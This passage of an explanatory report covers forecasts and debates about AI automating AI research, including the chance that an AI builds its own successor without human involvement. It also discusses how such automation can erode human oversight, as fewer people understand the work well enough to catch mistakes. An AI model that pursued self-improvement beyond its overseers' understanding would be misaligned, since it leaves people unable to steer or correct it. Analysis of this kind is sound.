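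The workshop report by Toner and colleagues, published in January 2026, describes broad agreement that companies were already using their best models to build better ones. Most participants expected this to increase. They held very different views on how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and deserved preparation. One worry was that it could happen inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were used outside it.

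Participants tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to four views of how automation could proceed. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the work and the gains compound. In the second, AI does the same, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next. In the third, some tasks are hard to automate and slow the rest. In the fourth, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

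Most of these disagreements correspond to a term in the growth model, and the workshop asked for evidence on each of them.

| Disagreement | Term in the model | Evidence the workshop asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Do the gains compound or fade? | Whether α exceeds β | How fast training methods are improving |
| Will some tasks resist automation? | h, the share of labour left to people | The size of the tasks companies delegate to AI, and whom they hire |
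| Will progress create new work for people? | Whether h rises again after it falls | Changes in what researchers do all day |
| Will compute hold research back? | K, and whether L can replace it | How companies divide spending among staff, agents and compute |
| Will AI that is good at AI research be good at other work? | None, since A covers only AI research | How much data AI needs to learn a new task |

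The last disagreement matters for chips because agents could become very good at improving training code, where they get results within minutes, but remain mediocre at factory work that takes months of trial and error.

Toner and colleagues also warn that new data may not settle the argument. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, one camp will see a lack of general intelligence, while the other will see clumsy software that will soon be fixed. If AI automates more tasks, one camp will expect the rest to follow, while the other will reply that the easy tasks went first. METR's finding of a doubled pace could be disputed in the same way, because it applies only to well-specified tasks.

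Companies have since published some of what the workshop wanted, including the share of work that AI leads. The largest remaining gap is in spending data. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI agents, which would help to show how much of the research effort now comes from AI. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals, which would answer the companies' objection about helping competitors.

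### Forecasts

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups thought post-training was the part most likely to speed up, and that a rapid acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

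They then imagined that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people on day-long tasks, partly because many already expected it by 2027. With so few participants, the medians could easily shift, but later results fit the forecasters' distinction between day-long tasks and month-long projects well. Agents now do very well on day-long tasks, but both of their papers were rejected in the shadow evaluations.

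In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa used a model with only eight parameters to predict that AI would do 99% of AI R&D by about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a higher probability of an earlier date. He puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. His main reason, which Anthropic also gives, is that most AI research is methodical engineering. Agents already do much of this work, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

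Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but expects it to make progress without them, only more slowly. This is plausible, but it leaves largely open whether AI can do the harder part of research judgement, which is recognising that an ordinary approach has failed. Clark also considers it a mildly negative sign that AI had produced no insight as striking since a famous move by Google DeepMind's Go program in 2016. The Navier–Stokes proof, four months after Clark wrote, weakened that objection.

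Such results led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to change his forecast. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. But the Navier–Stokes agents could check a finished proof exactly, and AI researchers usually can't check a finding that way. The mathematical results are therefore better evidence about the agents' ideas than about how fast the agents could improve a leading model.

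Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long argued that research depends on experiments and compute as well as reasoning, so adding many artificial researchers would not speed it up in proportion. In the simple model, this view means that α is low or that labour can't replace compute.

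These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than their dates suggest. A system might be able to build its successor in 2028, as Clark expects, without progress becoming three times as fast, if the successor were only slightly better or took as long to train as its predecessor. Clark expects the first demonstration to involve a model well behind the best. None of the forecasts requires AI to also design and manufacture the chips, which would presumably take longer.

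### The case for keeping people in the work

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, then both AI researchers at Meta, question whether removing people is the right goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), they propose building AI systems that are good at doing research with people, from choosing the problem to running the experiments. They argue that this would bring faster progress than aiming for full autonomy, because people and AI currently have different strengths, and would be safer, because people would still understand and steer the work.

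In the growth model, this means making people more productive at their share of the labour instead of reducing that share to zero. The evidence on research judgement gives this approach some support. In the shadow evaluations, the agents did the engineering well and then spent days on weak approaches. An experienced researcher could probably have redirected them in a few minutes, which would have barely slowed the work.

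The argument about speed gets weaker as agents improve. If agents do a month of work overnight, a person who needs a day to review it becomes the slowest part. A company would then have to choose between speed and human understanding. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences.

The argument about safety doesn't depend on people being faster. Chan and colleagues point out that automation can leave fewer people who know the research well enough to notice a mistake, while increasing the work they would have to check. Joint research would help preserve that knowledge, but only if people took a real part in the decisions. A researcher who approves every proposal an agent makes slows the work and doesn't provide much oversight.

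Nobody has yet tested directly whether research is faster when people and AI agents work together. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to compare the results of people alone, agents alone and mixed teams on real training problems, with the same budget for each. If mixed teams did best, companies would have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep people involved.
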